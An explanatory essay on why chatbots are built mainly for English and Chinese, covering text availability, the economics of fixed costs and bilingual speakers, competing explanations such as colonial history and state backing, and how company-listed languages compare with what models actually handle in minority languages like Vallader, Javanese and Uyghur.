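# Why chatbots are mostly built for English and Chinese, and what this means for minority and endangered languages

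## The claim about English and Chinese, and the concepts needed to test it

A chatbot is a program that converses with a person in text or speech. Companies use chatbots to deal with customers on their websites, learners practise languages with them, and since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many people have used general-purpose chatbots to look things up, write and study. Ethnologue, the source for Our World in Data's *living languages*, lists more than 7,000 living languages, but companies build and test chatbots first for a few large ones. Speakers of other languages get a weaker service unless they switch to a bigger language.

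The usual explanation is commercial. Bendel and Jabou (2024) gave it in *@llegra*, which describes a chatbot they had made for Vallader, a variety of Romansh with about 7,000 speakers in the Swiss Alps. They wrote that chatbots were often available in English or Chinese, which covered numerous countries, and that endangered languages had "not been of interest so far" because people used chatbots mainly for business and entertainment. In their view, a chatbot with hand-written rules would have taken too much time and money for such a language, but machine learning, especially language models, now offered a simpler and more powerful method.

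This is a background passage in an engineering paper, and Bendel and Jabou cite no source for the commercial motive or the cost of rules, though both are plausible. The passage combines four claims, about coverage, motive, the cost of rules and the saving from language models. Any of them could be true even if the others are false.

### Four propositions in one explanation

Bendel and Jabou also mention chatbots in Japanese, German, French, Spanish and Arabic, so their claim about coverage is only that a few big languages have most of the chatbots, with English and Chinese ahead of the rest. Anyone can test that by counting, once they have decided what makes a chatbot "available" in a language.

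Commercial motive is harder to test because it concerns companies' reasons. Adding and maintaining a language has a fixed cost, which does not depend on how many people use it. A company that earns something from each user will add a language when it expects those earnings to exceed the fixed cost, so languages with many well-off speakers come first. But the same ranking would appear if companies ignored revenue and simply used whatever text the web offered, since the languages with the most customers also tend to have the most text. Only languages with a large market but little text, or the reverse, can separate the two explanations. A further complication is that European users particularly like a chatbot in the language of their country, according to Bendel and Jabou, so some demand remains even where people could manage in English.

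The proposition about rules rests on the claim that they are "too expensive", which depends on the budget and the job. Almost any cost is too high compared with what advertisers would pay to reach 7,000 Vallader speakers, but a linguist's salary for a year may be small compared with a government's budget for language teaching. Rules that let a chatbot give a museum's opening hours also take far less work to write than rules for open conversation.

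The saving from language models goes to a developer who rents a model that another company has trained, and only if that model can already handle the language. Bendel (2026), in *Chatbots for Dead, Endangered, and Extinct Languages*, recalls that a first attempt at a Romansh chatbot failed on OpenAI's GPT-3, and that the breakthrough came with its successor, GPT-4. The improvement came from a change that OpenAI had made for its own reasons, and the developers' budget hardly mattered.

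The propositions are also in tension. If language models have made it cheap to add a new language, high cost cannot explain why companies still leave languages out. Low revenue would have to explain more of these omissions, or else something other than the market would, such as a lack of text or of people to test the result.

### How a chatbot comes to speak a language

In a rule-based system, people write the responses or the grammar by hand. The classic example is ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The program scans a typed sentence for keywords, then tries the templates that belong to the keyword it finds (Weizenbaum, 1966). One template is (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. It splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A matching rule then puts the third part,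 "hate", into a stock frame to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If the program finds no keyword, it prints a generic remark or returns to something from earlier in the conversation.

Weizenbaum kept the keywords and rules in a separate file, the script, so the same program could run in any language for which somebody wrote a script. Welsh and German scripts existed by 1966. Bendel and Jabou list Welsh as a threatened language, so the claim that such languages have "not been of interest so far" is too strong, though one Welsh script is little evidence of a market.

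Writing an ELIZA script in another language takes more than translation. The Welsh word for "father" is *tad*, but "my father" is *fy nhad*, "your father" is *dy dad* and "her father" is *ei thad*. ELIZA looks up each word as the user typed it, so a Welsh rule about fathers needs all four forms. In some languages a single verb can take thousands of forms, too many to list one by one, so linguists hand-write a finite-state transducer, a machine that links each word form to its dictionary form and grammatical features. Given *nhad*, it would return *tad* with a note of the sound change. This work requires somebody who knows the grammar thoroughly, but very little text.

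A machine-learned system derives its behaviour from examples. The kind that underlies most current chatbots is the large language model, which a company trains on very large amounts of text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, pieces that are often parts of words; a language model reads and writes in tokens, and companies price its use by them. For each position in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token which really comes next gets a higher probability. In symbols, for a text of T tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the loss

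L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

A second round of training, on sample conversations, turns this text-continuer into something that answers questions.

The formula does not refer to any language. Welsh text and English text adjust the same parameters, so text in one language can change how well the model predicts another. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on many languages at once, with English, Russian, or both as the large "pivot" language. Using both gave the best results for most languages. The researchers measured the loss above on text the model had not seen, and a model that predicts a language better does not necessarily converse well in it. Still, speakers of a small language might benefit in this way from a model that nobody trained with them in mind.

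The two methods therefore need different resources. Hand-written rules could be more practical for a language with a good grammar book, a few willing linguists and hardly any websites, while learning from text could be more practical for a language with plenty of text and no grammarians.

### Minority, endangered and low-resource

Writers on this subject often use three words as if they meant the same. A minority language is one that fewer people speak than the dominant language of the same country or region. An endangered language is at risk of losing its speakers, often because children are no longer learning it. A low-resource language has little text, speech or annotated data for building software, however many people speak it. (Bendel keeps two further terms apart: a dead language such as Latin has no native speakers but survives in schools and churches, while an extinct one such as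 Akkadian survives mostly in written records that scholars have to reconstruct.)

Researchers do not agree even on the meaning of "low-resource", the last of the three. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviews 150 papers that used the term and finds definitions based on politics and money, people and devices, data and tools, and how much say a community has in what gets built. The most common criterion, at 39.8%, was a shortage of labelled data, meaning text or speech that people have annotated for training. Some of the languages in those papers have few speakers, but Quechua, in South America, has millions.

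*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) reports that Javanese has more than 69 million speakers and Icelandic about 320,000, yet Icelandic has disproportionately more material online. *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection of non-English web text for training language models, allows a rough measure of the gap.

| Language | Words in FineWeb2 (billions) | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 588.6 | 5.82 TB |
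| Mandarin Chinese | 543.5 | 2.42 TB |
| Indonesian | 60.3 | 348.65 GB |
| Icelandic | 1.70 | 10.27 GB |
| Basque | 0.71 | 4.30 GB |
| Latin | 0.71 | 3.86 GB |
| Welsh | 0.52 | 2.50 GB |
| Central Kurdish (80th largest) | 0.24 | 2.39 GB |
| Javanese | outside the 80 largest | under 2.39 GB |

That comes to about 5,300 words of Icelandic per speaker. Javanese has less than 35 bytes per speaker, or about six words. Latin has more text in total than Javanese, although it has no native speakers.

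The figures cover only public web pages, so they exclude Javanese in private messages. A program sorted the pages by language, and it may have counted pages that mix Javanese with Indonesian as Indonesian. Corrections for these limits would have to be enormous to close the gap. The Indonesian row suggests part of the reason. Javanese has 69 million speakers, but it is a minority language because more people in Indonesia speak Indonesian, and Javanese speakers presumably do much of their public writing in Indonesian. Icelandic has far fewer speakers, but it is the dominant language of a state.

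A more endangered language can have better digital support than a less endangered one. About 2,000 of the 300,000 Cherokee people in the United States speak Cherokee, and Ethnologue classes the language as endangered. Kalaallisut has about 50,000 speakers and is the official language of Greenland. Yet, as *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* points out, Ethnologue rates Cherokee's digital support higher than Kalaallisut's.

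Khanna and Li generalize this by scoring 7,613 languages on vitality, based on speaker numbers and transmission between generations, and on "digitality", based on web pages, Wikipedia, datasets and models. They then divide the languages into four groups. About 33% are strong on both scores, 36% are weak on both, and 6% have more presence online than their vitality would suggest. They call the remaining 27%, some 2,000 languages, "Invisible Giants", meaning languages that have high vitality but are nearly absent online.

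Separating the two scores is useful, but the group sizes are less reliable. Khanna and Li say they divided the languages at the median, which should put half on each side, but their shares put 60% above the line for vitality. They also describe the Invisible Giants as languages with millions of speakers, which cannot be true of most of them, since only a few hundred languages have even one million. Khanna and Li reject scarcity of data as an explanation and argue that institutions chose to invest in some languages and not in others, following divisions created by colonial rule. This view competes with the market explanation, or perhaps explains why the markets look as they do.

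### What "built for a language" means when one model answers in many

A chatbot like ELIZA could respond in Welsh only if somebody had written a Welsh script for it. A current model will attempt an answer in almost any language a user types, whether or not its developers considered that language. "Built for" a language can now refer to several kinds of work, and a company can do one without the others.

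The choice of languages begins with the training data. Common Crawl, whose free archive of web pages supplies much of the text for language models, acknowledged in December 2024 that its data had always leaned towards English. It has since asked volunteers for addresses of pages in other languages, and by September 2025, according to *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers*, 67 people had helped it add more than 4,700. Developers then choose which of the collected documents to use. The open model *Apertus* (2025) used the best documents in 20 languages and a random sample of those in all the others. The 20 included Danish, Greek and Standard Arabic but not Korean, although the collection held slightly more documents in Korean than in Standard Arabic. The number of documents alone therefore did not decide which languages were filtered for quality.

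The kind of text also matters. In FineWeb2, about 70% of the 1,868 language-script pairs get more than half their documents from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. Even if a model was trained on text in one of these languages, that text may well contain no everyday requests, such as someone asking for a bus timetable.

Testing requires people who know the language. It took a native speaker to notice that the Vallader chatbot kept slipping into other varieties of Romansh. Swinehart, Nguyen and Yeh (2025), in *A protocol for evaluating AI chatbots’ capabilities for low-resource language teachers*, had 46 teachers of 26 languages try Microsoft's Copilot on teaching tasks and rate the results. The teachers rated it higher in better-resourced languages, but those who taught low-resource languages still generally found its output potentially useful. A chatbot has to be more reliable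 to be useful to a child learning from it alone than to a teacher, who can correct its mistakes.

Safety work means training a model to refuse dangerous requests and to respond with care to, say, a user in crisis, and then checking that it does. Some of what a company teaches a model in English may carry over to other languages, since the model uses the same parameters for all of them. The company has to measure how much carries over to each language, and it won't know for languages in which it has no testers.

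A chatbot's voice is often a separate product from the model that writes its text. GPT-4 supplied the Vallader chatbot's text, but the speech came from a small Swiss firm that had recorded Vallader years earlier. A chatbot without a voice may be of little use to communities that seldom write their language, even if it writes the language well.

An officially supported language is one in which the company says its product works, but a model may write decent sentences in a language its maker has never listed and write poorly in one it has. How many languages chatbots cover therefore depends heavily on the standard applied. If producing recognisable sentences is enough, chatbots already cover many languages besides English and Chinese. If a language also needs selected data, native testers, safety checks and a voice, the list is much shorter, and companies publish little that would let an outsider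 compile it.

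## Economic theory: fixed costs, market size and bilingual speakers

A formula makes the commercial explanation easier to examine. If a company cares only about profit, its yearly gain from adding a language is

N[(1 − b)a(r − c) + bd] − F.

N is the number of speakers, and b is the share of them who already use the product in another language. Among the others, a is the share who would start using it if it worked in their own language. Each year, a new user brings in revenue r, from a subscription or advertising, and costs c to serve, since every answer takes computing time. Existing users bring in only an extra margin, d, perhaps because they use the product more or are less likely to cancel. F is the fixed cost per year, including a yearly share of any one-off expense.

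A company would want at least a positive gain. Its engineers have limited time, so a language with a small positive gain may wait for years behind more profitable projects. The company also has to guess most of these numbers. If it has never offered its product in a language, it can hardly know the value of a. In *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way*, Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2024) ask whether the low profits that developers expect from small communities match what they could earn there.

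### Two invented languages

If all 7,000 speakers of a language the size of Vallader already use the chatbot in German, then b = 1 and the term for new users disappears. If each speaker brings in an extra $2 a year, the return before fixed cost is 7,000 × $2 = $14,000.

The next example is a language with 50 million speakers in a poor country. Of these speakers, 10% already use the product in another language (b = 0.1), and 5% of the rest would start (a = 0.05). Each new user adds a margin of $0.50 a year, and each existing user adds an extra $0.10. The annual return per speaker is 0.9 × 0.05 × $0.50 + 0.1 × $0.10 = $0.0325, or $1.625 million for all speakers. These numbers and the two fixed costs in the table are invented.

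| | Small bilingual language | Large poor language |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 7,000 | 50 million |
| Return per speaker before F | $2.00 | $0.0325 |
| Total return before F | $14,000 | $1,625,000 |
| Gain if F = $500,000 | −$486,000 | $1,125,000 |
| Gain if F = $10,000 | $4,000 | $1,615,000 |

A speaker of the small language is worth about 60 times as much to the company as a speaker of the large one, but there are so few of them that each would have to bring in an extra $71 a year to cover a fixed cost of $500,000. Cutting the fixed cost to $10,000 turns the loss into a gain of $4,000 a year, which is too little to interest many managers.

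The large language is profitable at either fixed cost, as long as new users bring in more than they cost. If each new user instead costs $0.30 more than they bring in, the company loses $175,000 a year before paying any fixed cost. Lowering the fixed cost would not reduce this loss, and doubling the number of speakers would double it. A company might still accept the loss for a while if it expected incomes to rise.

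Such a loss is quite possible, because poverty lowers r without lowering c. Siminyu, Kalipe and colleagues (2021) cite an estimate in *AI4D*, a report on a programme for African languages, that the top 100 languages in language technology covered 96% of world GDP but less than 60% of the world's people. Running costs can even be higher for languages whose speakers are poorer. According to *The African Language Tax* (2026), a Nigerian financial company whose chatbot handled a million queries a month at GPT-5 prices would pay about $183,000 a year in English and $247,000 in Hausa. That difference can also make d negative if an existing customer switches from English to Hausa and pays no more than before.

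So cheaper development could make chatbots viable in small languages whose speakers are well off. Chatbots in widely spoken languages whose speakers are poor need a lower cost per answer, richer users or outside funding.

### What the fixed cost pays for

For some small languages, the part of F that comes from building a model that knows the language has shrunk a great deal. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dialogue games in 30 languages, and GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 in Maltese and 91.8 in English. The work surrounding the model has not necessarily become cheaper.

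Recognising which language a text is in sounds trivial, but Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* that it can commit a platform to much more work. A platform that shows it can recognise a language makes an implicit promise, because users may then reasonably expect it to moderate posts in that language, detect abuse, enforce its rules and rank content sensibly. For each added language, the company has to coordinate people who write policy, label examples, handle trust and safety, and deal with regional law. They write that this can take significantly more effort than the technical work and brings no clear revenue.

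Dent and colleagues give the example of Louisiana Creole, which has a few thousand speakers and active revival groups on Facebook and Discord. Automatic translation often misidentifies it as French. When they typed a Louisiana Creole sentence into Google Translate, the program identified it as Bambara, a West African language, and produced nonsense about coffee. Users can override the program's choice by selecting Haitian Creole or French from a menu, but Louisiana Creole is not listed. Dent and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to recognize the language in a revival group's posts, because such a group uses only two or three languages. They suspect that companies hold back partly because recognizing a language would commit them to supporting it in other ways.

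They offer no budget or interviews to support this, and a company could also leave a language off its menu because nobody thought of it. Still, their account shows why F has no single value. A company spends very little if it lets its model attempt Vallader without promising anything. If it lists Vallader as an officially supported language, it must also pay for testers, moderators and lawyers, and perhaps for translated menus and help pages. The $10,000 and the $500,000 in the table could be the costs of supporting the same language at two different levels. This may be why current chatbots attempt so many more languages than their makers list.

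F may also be higher for a small language, since the company has to create things that a large language already has. The teams that Siminyu and colleagues describe found that some African languages had no standard spelling, and had to settle the spelling with university departments and bodies such as the Ewe Academy in Togo. Good translators and linguists were hard to find, and the teams learned to hire more than one so that they could check each other's work.

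### Radio stations and medicines

Economists studied how fixed costs affect small groups long before companies sold chatbots. Waldfogel (1999), in *Preference Externalities*, imagines someone in Fargo, North Dakota, who wants Afghan food. Because a restaurant has fixed costs, this person can eat Afghan food only if enough other people in Fargo want it too, regardless of how many prefer hamburgers.

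Waldfogel tested the idea on 246 American radio markets, where a station costs the same to run however many people tune in. Markets with a million more inhabitants had about two more stations, but people benefited mainly from neighbours with similar tastes. Markets with more Hispanic inhabitants had more Spanish-language stations, while those with more non-Hispanic inhabitants had, if anything, fewer. Hispanic people's listening depended on the number of stations aimed at them and hardly on the number of other stations. Waldfogel points out that none of this requires station owners to be prejudiced. It may even be efficient, because an extra station can cost more than it is worth to a small audience.

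A chatbot company pays for every answer, whereas a radio station pays nothing extra for one more listener, so for radio c is zero and even a poor audience is worth a little to advertisers. But English-speaking chatbot users help to pay for a model that may also handle Spanish or Vallader, while English-speaking radio listeners do nothing for a Spanish-language station. Waldfogel expected satellite and internet radio to help people with unusual tastes, because a station could gather its listeners from the whole country. Chatbot companies already sell worldwide, but Vallader has only about 7,000 speakers in total.

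Companies tend to develop more products for larger markets, but how many more is much less certain. Medicines are a useful comparison because developing a drug has a high fixed cost and some diseases affect few people. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used changes in the age of the American population, which drug companies did not cause. They found that a 1% larger potential market brought 4 to 6% more new drugs of that type, including generic copies. Using newer data, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, estimated that a 1% larger market brought only 0.23% more. They studied innovation and excluded copies, which may explain some of the gap, but estimates that differ roughly twentyfold are little help in predicting how companies will respond to the market for a language. In theory, a language with more revenue behind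 it has a better chance of being supported, but the theory does not establish how much revenue is enough.

The lack of a product also does not prove that a market treats a group badly. *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2014) explains why with an example. A majority has 1,000 members and a minority has 500, and each group buys only products made for it. The first product for a group attracts a quarter of its members, the second another eighth, the third another sixteenth, and so on. Every product costs 100 to supply, customers pay 1 each, and products for the same group share its customers equally.

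The majority then gets four products, which earn about 117 each and cover their cost. A fifth would reduce earnings to 97 each, which is too little. The minority gets one product, which earns 125, because two would earn only 94 each. The majority's fourth product adds only 31 people who would otherwise buy nothing, and takes the rest of its customers from the other three. A second product for the minority would add about 62 new people at the same cost. A planner who valued everybody equally would still give the minority fewer products than the majority, but more than one.

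Berry and colleagues applied the method to American radio in 2005 and found that the mix of stations was what a planner would choose if they valued a non-Hispanic listener 1.5 to 2 times as much as a Hispanic one. The same reasoning could apply to chatbots. A new chatbot for English speakers probably takes most of its users from existing ones, while the first good chatbot in another language may reach people who had none. That benefit is much smaller if those people were already using a chatbot in English. Berry and colleagues also warn that once groups use each other's products, only data can show which group the market favours.

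### When speakers can use another language

Many speakers of minority languages also speak a more widely used language. Caminal (2010), in *Markets and linguistic diversity*, argues that this bilingualism may bias markets against the minority language. A broadcaster in Catalonia that works in Spanish can reach Catalan speakers, the rest of Catalonia and the rest of Spain. If it works in Catalan, it loses most of that audience. Catalan speakers may value a Catalan programme enough to make up for the loss, but the broadcaster cannot collect all of that value from them. It therefore sometimes chooses Spanish when Catalan would have been better for society as a whole.

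In a later summary of this work, Caminal gives figures for Catalonia, where Catalan is the family language of roughly half the population. Catalan accounted for 24% of the television audience, 43% of the radio audience, 22% of newspapers, 20% of books and almost no films. Publicly funded stations supplied most of the radio and television in Catalan, while private stations supplied only a small part of the radio and even less of the television.

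In the formula, a speaker who already uses the product in another language is worth d, and one who does not is worth a(r − c) on average. A rise in bilingual use therefore lowers the company's gain when d is smaller than a(r − c), which is probably common. In the hypothetical example of a large language, however, d is 10 cents and a(r − c) is 2.5 cents, so the tenth of speakers who are bilingual users supply nearly a third of the return. Where most people are too poor to become customers, those who already use the product in English or French may be the best reason to add their first language.

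Competition can raise d too. Caminal also considers companies that can offer the same product in more than one language, which fits chatbots better than the case of a broadcaster choosing between two languages. If translation is expensive, the bias against the minority language remains. If it is cheap, companies translate mostly to win customers from each other, and may even produce more in the minority language than is efficient. Suppose a rival chatbot adds Vallader, and a tenth of the 7,000 speakers, each worth $20 a year to the company, would switch to it. By adding Vallader as well, the company keeps $14,000 a year, or $2 per speaker, the same d as in the first invented case. If this mechanism is important, companies should tend to add the same languages soon after one another. Adding a language can also be worthwhile for each company even when speakers gain little from the second and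 third versions.

### How leaving a language out can make it less profitable

The formula treats this year's numbers as fixed, but a decision not to support a language can change next year's. People who cannot use a chatbot in their own language may start to use it in another, which raises b. This can happen even when the chatbot nominally supports their language. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), which is about Hakka, a Chinese language, points out that a chatbot may produce unstable spelling, mishear its users or slip into the dominant language. People then have to switch languages to get a task done, and they write less in their own. Khanna and Li describe how less writing online leads to less training data and worse performance, which discourages speakers further.

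Another invented case shows how this affects the company's decision. A language has a million speakers, a is 0.1, r − c is $5 and d is $0.10. When a fifth of the speakers use the product in another language, the return is $420,000, which is $80,000 less than the fixed cost of $500,000. When three fifths do, the return drops to $260,000 and the shortfall triples to $240,000, so a government that wanted to cover it would pay less by acting early.

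The tools for a language also depend on one another. Programs that transcribe speech need written text to learn from, and collecting text is much faster with a program that can transcribe speech. Both need a program that can recognise the language. Dent and colleagues call this a structural deadlock, in which work on each tool waits for progress on the others. They say radio archives hold enough speech to improve matters for many languages, but much of it is unusable without the other tools.

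Each step in the loop is plausible, but the loop's speed is unknown. Khanna and Li acknowledge that they have no data over time, so they cannot show whether the gap between languages is widening. The loop can also break, as it did for Romansh when GPT-4 arrived. And the members of the Louisiana Creole groups write their language online with hardly any software because they want to keep it alive.

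### Who would pay for language data

Somebody could weaken the loop by collecting text and recordings and publishing them for anyone to use, but whoever pays for the collection receives only part of the benefit. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else and the owner cannot keep others from using it. An openly published collection of Kurdish sentences fits this definition almost exactly.

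Suppose such a collection costs $30,000 and would save each of five companies $10,000 in fixed costs. Together they would save $50,000, but no single company will spend $30,000 to save $10,000. Each also has reason to wait, hoping another will pay. Schools and dictionary makers would benefit too, but they have even less to spend. These figures are also invented, but the problem depends on many users sharing the benefit, not on the exact amounts.

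A company can solve the problem for itself by keeping the collection private. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) reports that individual researchers, emigrants and private firms have all gathered Kurdish data but often did not release it. Nobody can build on this work, so the next project has to start again. Closed data can also protect a company from competitors. Siminyu and colleagues quote a UNESCO report warning that new firms without access to data may be unable to challenge established ones.

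The economic case for public funding is therefore stronger for open data than for a chatbot, because a company could charge for a chatbot. But this case assumes that speakers want material in their language to be published. Some owners of African-language material were suspicious when teams supported by Siminyu and colleagues asked for it. Khanna and Li propose trusts through which communities would control how others collect, use and earn money from their data. The data would be somewhat less open, but it would be used with the communities' consent.

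### Explanations that do not start from profit

*Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) states as a general fact that private developers focus on widely spoken languages with commercial potential. There are at least four competing explanations.

Khanna and Li begin with colonial rule, which treated local languages as inferior. In their account, character encodings, keyboards and search engines were later designed mainly for Western languages, and today's training data reflects this. If they are right, a language from a formerly colonised region should have less support than a European one with as many speakers. Their map fits this prediction: languages in much of Africa have less presence online than their strength would suggest, and those in much of Europe have more. But Europeans are also richer, so the profit formula predicts nearly the same map. Their main example compares Icelandic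 and Javanese, which differ in official status and their speakers' income as well as in colonial history.

A better test would compare languages whose speakers are equally numerous, rich and likely to use another language. Colonial rule may have done its damage by leaving people poor, schooling them in French or English and failing to provide keyboards for their languages. In that case r, b and F already include the damage, and adding colonial history to a statistical model that contains them would not improve its predictions. If developers still regard some languages as less worthy of their effort, a gap should remain between otherwise similar languages.

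Universities may contribute to the neglect for reasons unrelated to sales. Dent and colleagues write that leading conferences on language technology favour new and exciting methods, so a paper that applies a proven method to a neglected language tends to end up at a less prestigious workshop. *Structural Silence* (2026) describes the same problem with datasets for small languages, which researchers treat as groundwork rather than publishable results. Companies build on published tools and data, so these habits raise F for some languages and lower it for others. If this explanation is right, a language with an active research group should be better covered than its market size would predict. Coverage should also improve when conferences and funders change what they reward, even if speakers become no richer.

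Governments can change the calculation more directly by paying part of F or by refusing to buy products that do not work in their language. If lobbying by states matters a great deal, official status should count for more than the number of speakers. We would then expect Maltese and Icelandic to be well served, but not Kurdish, which has many millions of speakers but no state of its own. We would also expect new support to follow laws and contracts more closely than rising incomes. The effect of lobbying is hard to isolate, because an official language also accumulates laws, schoolbooks and news that models can learn from. States also often favour technology with economic or military value, according to Mihalcea and colleagues. Dent and colleagues report that some security agencies have built complete sets of tools for smaller languages but cannot release them.

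The prestige explanation departs furthest from the formula. A company can gain attention, goodwill and job applicants by announcing a record number of languages. It would then have reason to choose languages that already have recordings or Bible translations, give them only limited support, and release the result as free research instead of a finished product. Omnilingual ASR, a commercial speech-recognition project that Dent and colleagues mention, covers more than 1,600 languages, far more than subscriptions or advertising could plausibly pay for one by one. One could keep the profit explanation by counting goodwill as part of r, but it could then account for any language a company chose to add.

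## Which languages are served, and what predicts it

If profit, available text, official status or prestige decides which languages companies support, the lists they publish should reflect it. OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT* lists 59 languages, or 60 counting English, which is presumably left out because it is the default. Google lists 109 for its Gemini models, including all 60 of ChatGPT's. Anthropic's *How to use Claude in your preferred language* lists only ten, and Chinese is not one of them.

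These totals can't be used to rank the chatbots, because the companies count different things. OpenAI and Anthropic list the languages of their menus and buttons, though Anthropic adds that people can chat with Claude in any language. Google lists the languages its models can understand and write. According to Google's *Change Gemini's language*, the app's language setting changes the menus and notifications, but users can type in any supported language regardless.

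Companies' statements to developers are even less precise. Anthropic tells them that Claude handles most languages that use characters from standard Unicode, the international system that gives every written character a number. Taken literally, that could mean thousands of languages, far more than any company could test with native speakers. OpenAI describes its models as "optimized for English", though it trains them on text in many languages.

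Fewer languages are available in speech than in text. Android Authority's *The Gemini app's mic just got a major upgrade for multilingual users* reported that in June 2026 the app's microphone began to accept more than 70 languages, even mixed within one command. Google's home assistant is less widely available. It was limited to the United States, Canada and Mexico until April 2026, when Google opened early access in 16 more countries and seven more languages, according to TechInsights' *Google Expands Gemini for Home Globally* (2026). A Welsh speaker can therefore type to Gemini in Welsh, which it officially supports, but may be unable to use the home assistant in that language.

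### States, text and speakers

ChatGPT's list of 60 languages closely matches official status. Of these, 54 are an official language of a sovereign state, or in practice its main one, including Catalan, which is official in Andorra. The other six are Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Punjabi and Telugu, which are each official in an Indian state and have tens of millions of speakers. The list also includes 22 of the European Union's 24 official languages. It omits Yoruba and Kurdish, which each have many millions of speakers but are not the main language of any state.

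Ranking languages by the amount of text online gives a similar order. The next table shows the word counts from FineWeb2, the collection of web text described earlier, and adds the two longer lists.

| Language | Words in FineWeb2 (billions) | On ChatGPT's list | On Gemini's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 588.6 | yes | yes |
| Mandarin Chinese | 543.5 | yes | yes |
| Indonesian | 60.3 | yes | yes |
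| Icelandic | 1.70 | yes | yes |
| Basque | 0.71 | no | yes |
| Latin | 0.71 | no | yes |
| Welsh | 0.52 | no | yes |
| Central Kurdish | 0.24 | no | "Kurdish", variety not stated |
| Javanese | outside the 80 largest | no | yes |

In this small sample, a cutoff of about a billion words of text perfectly predicts which languages are on ChatGPT's list. But the languages above the cutoff are also the ones that have official status, so the effects of text and official status can't be separated here. Speaker numbers predict the list less well than either, since Javanese has over 200 times as many speakers as Icelandic but only Icelandic is on the list.

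Maltese and Irish are the only official EU languages missing from ChatGPT's list, so a state's backing is not always enough. GPT-5.4 did as well in Maltese as in English in the dialogue games mentioned earlier, so lack of ability doesn't explain why Maltese is missing. The absence of Hebrew is harder to explain. It is the main language of a rich country and has plenty of text online, so profit, text and official status would all predict its inclusion. Its right-to-left script can't be the obstacle, since Arabic, Persian and Urdu are on the list. Some inclusions and omissions may be accidents, so any single one is weak evidence of a motive.

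Revenue doesn't easily explain Google's longer list. It includes Latin and Esperanto, whose users can all use a chatbot in another language, and Hawaiian and Corsican, whose speakers are few and bilingual. In the gain formula, b is close to 1 and N is small for all four. The amount of available text explains Latin better, but it doesn't explain Javanese. Perhaps Google lists whatever languages its models can handle, which would fit a low fixed cost for promising only modest support. That support doesn't extend to all of Google's own models. The same page omits Uyghur, Odia, Assamese and five other languages from the list for its text embedding models, which programs use to search documents by meaning. A developer building a Uyghur chatbot to look up answers in a library of Uyghur leaflets would have an officially supported model for the conversation but not for the search.

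### Why Chinese comes second

Nearly half of all web addresses lead to pages in English, so it is hard to train a model on web text without favouring English. Chinese has no such lead, and FineWeb2 contains slightly fewer words of Mandarin than of Russian. The comparison is rough because Chinese is written without spaces, so the word count depends on how a program divides the text, and because web crawlers may miss much of what Chinese people write inside apps. Still, based on public web text alone, Russian would have about as strong a claim to second place as Chinese.

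The home market is a better explanation. China has 1.4 billion people, most of whom cannot use English instead, and many companies that compete for them. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2025) reports that these companies had registered 302 generative AI services with the government by January 2025. The paper also collects the little that Chinese developers disclose about their training data. Yi's developers name only English and Chinese, and InternLM2's say that pages in those two languages make up 86.46% of their web data. DeepSeek says only that its coverage extends beyond the two.

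Wang and colleagues then considered four possible priorities that Chinese developers' models might reveal. The developers might aim at the same international tests as everyone else, in which case their models would have the same strengths as Western ones. Or they might put extra work into Mandarin alone, all the languages of China, or the bigger languages of the region, such as Japanese and Korean. Each of these last three choices should make Chinese models better than Western ones in a different set of languages.

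The comparison covered six Chinese and four Western models and 21 languages and varieties. One test measured how well a model predicts a text compared with its English version. In another, the models answered questions about short passages. Across languages, the average results of the two groups had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The one exception was Mandarin, where the Chinese models were better. The Chinese models were also good at French and German, but sometimes could not even identify Kazakh or Uyghur, two languages spoken in China.

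This supports the view that Chinese owes part of its position to domestic developers, who gave it more attention than Western companies did. But the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the six Chinese models is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further, so an American company had already made most of the choices about its languages. All ten models were also small, with seven to nine billion parameters. And two groups of developers who never looked at the same tests would still get similar results if both trained on Common Crawl. Wang and colleagues mention both shared training resources and shared tests, but their results cannot separate their effects.

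### Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian and Zhuang

China's banknotes carry text in four minority languages: Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Zhuang. Of these, ChatGPT's list of supported languages includes only Mongolian, and Google's includes Mongolian and Uyghur. Neither company says which Mongolian script it supports. People in China write Mongolian in its traditional vertical script, while the state of Mongolia mostly uses Cyrillic, so the support may be of little use in China. The same problem applies to Kazakh, which is on both lists but which Kazakhs in China write in Arabic letters.

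Foreign companies with no obvious market for Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur seem to serve these languages best. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,663 items in the three languages, covering basic language skills, cultural knowledge and safety. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly scored higher than the Chinese models Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2, even though Chinese companies share a country with the speakers and have easier access to their schoolbooks and newspapers.

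Gemini's lead may be partly inflated, because Li and colleagues used another Gemini model to draft the questions on culture and specialist knowledge. Experts corrected the drafts, but a model may still find questions from its own family easier. Claude would not have this advantage. Gemini also did about as well in basic Tibetan as in basic Uyghur, although Google lists only Uyghur as supported, which is another sign that a model's abilities can differ from its list of supported languages.

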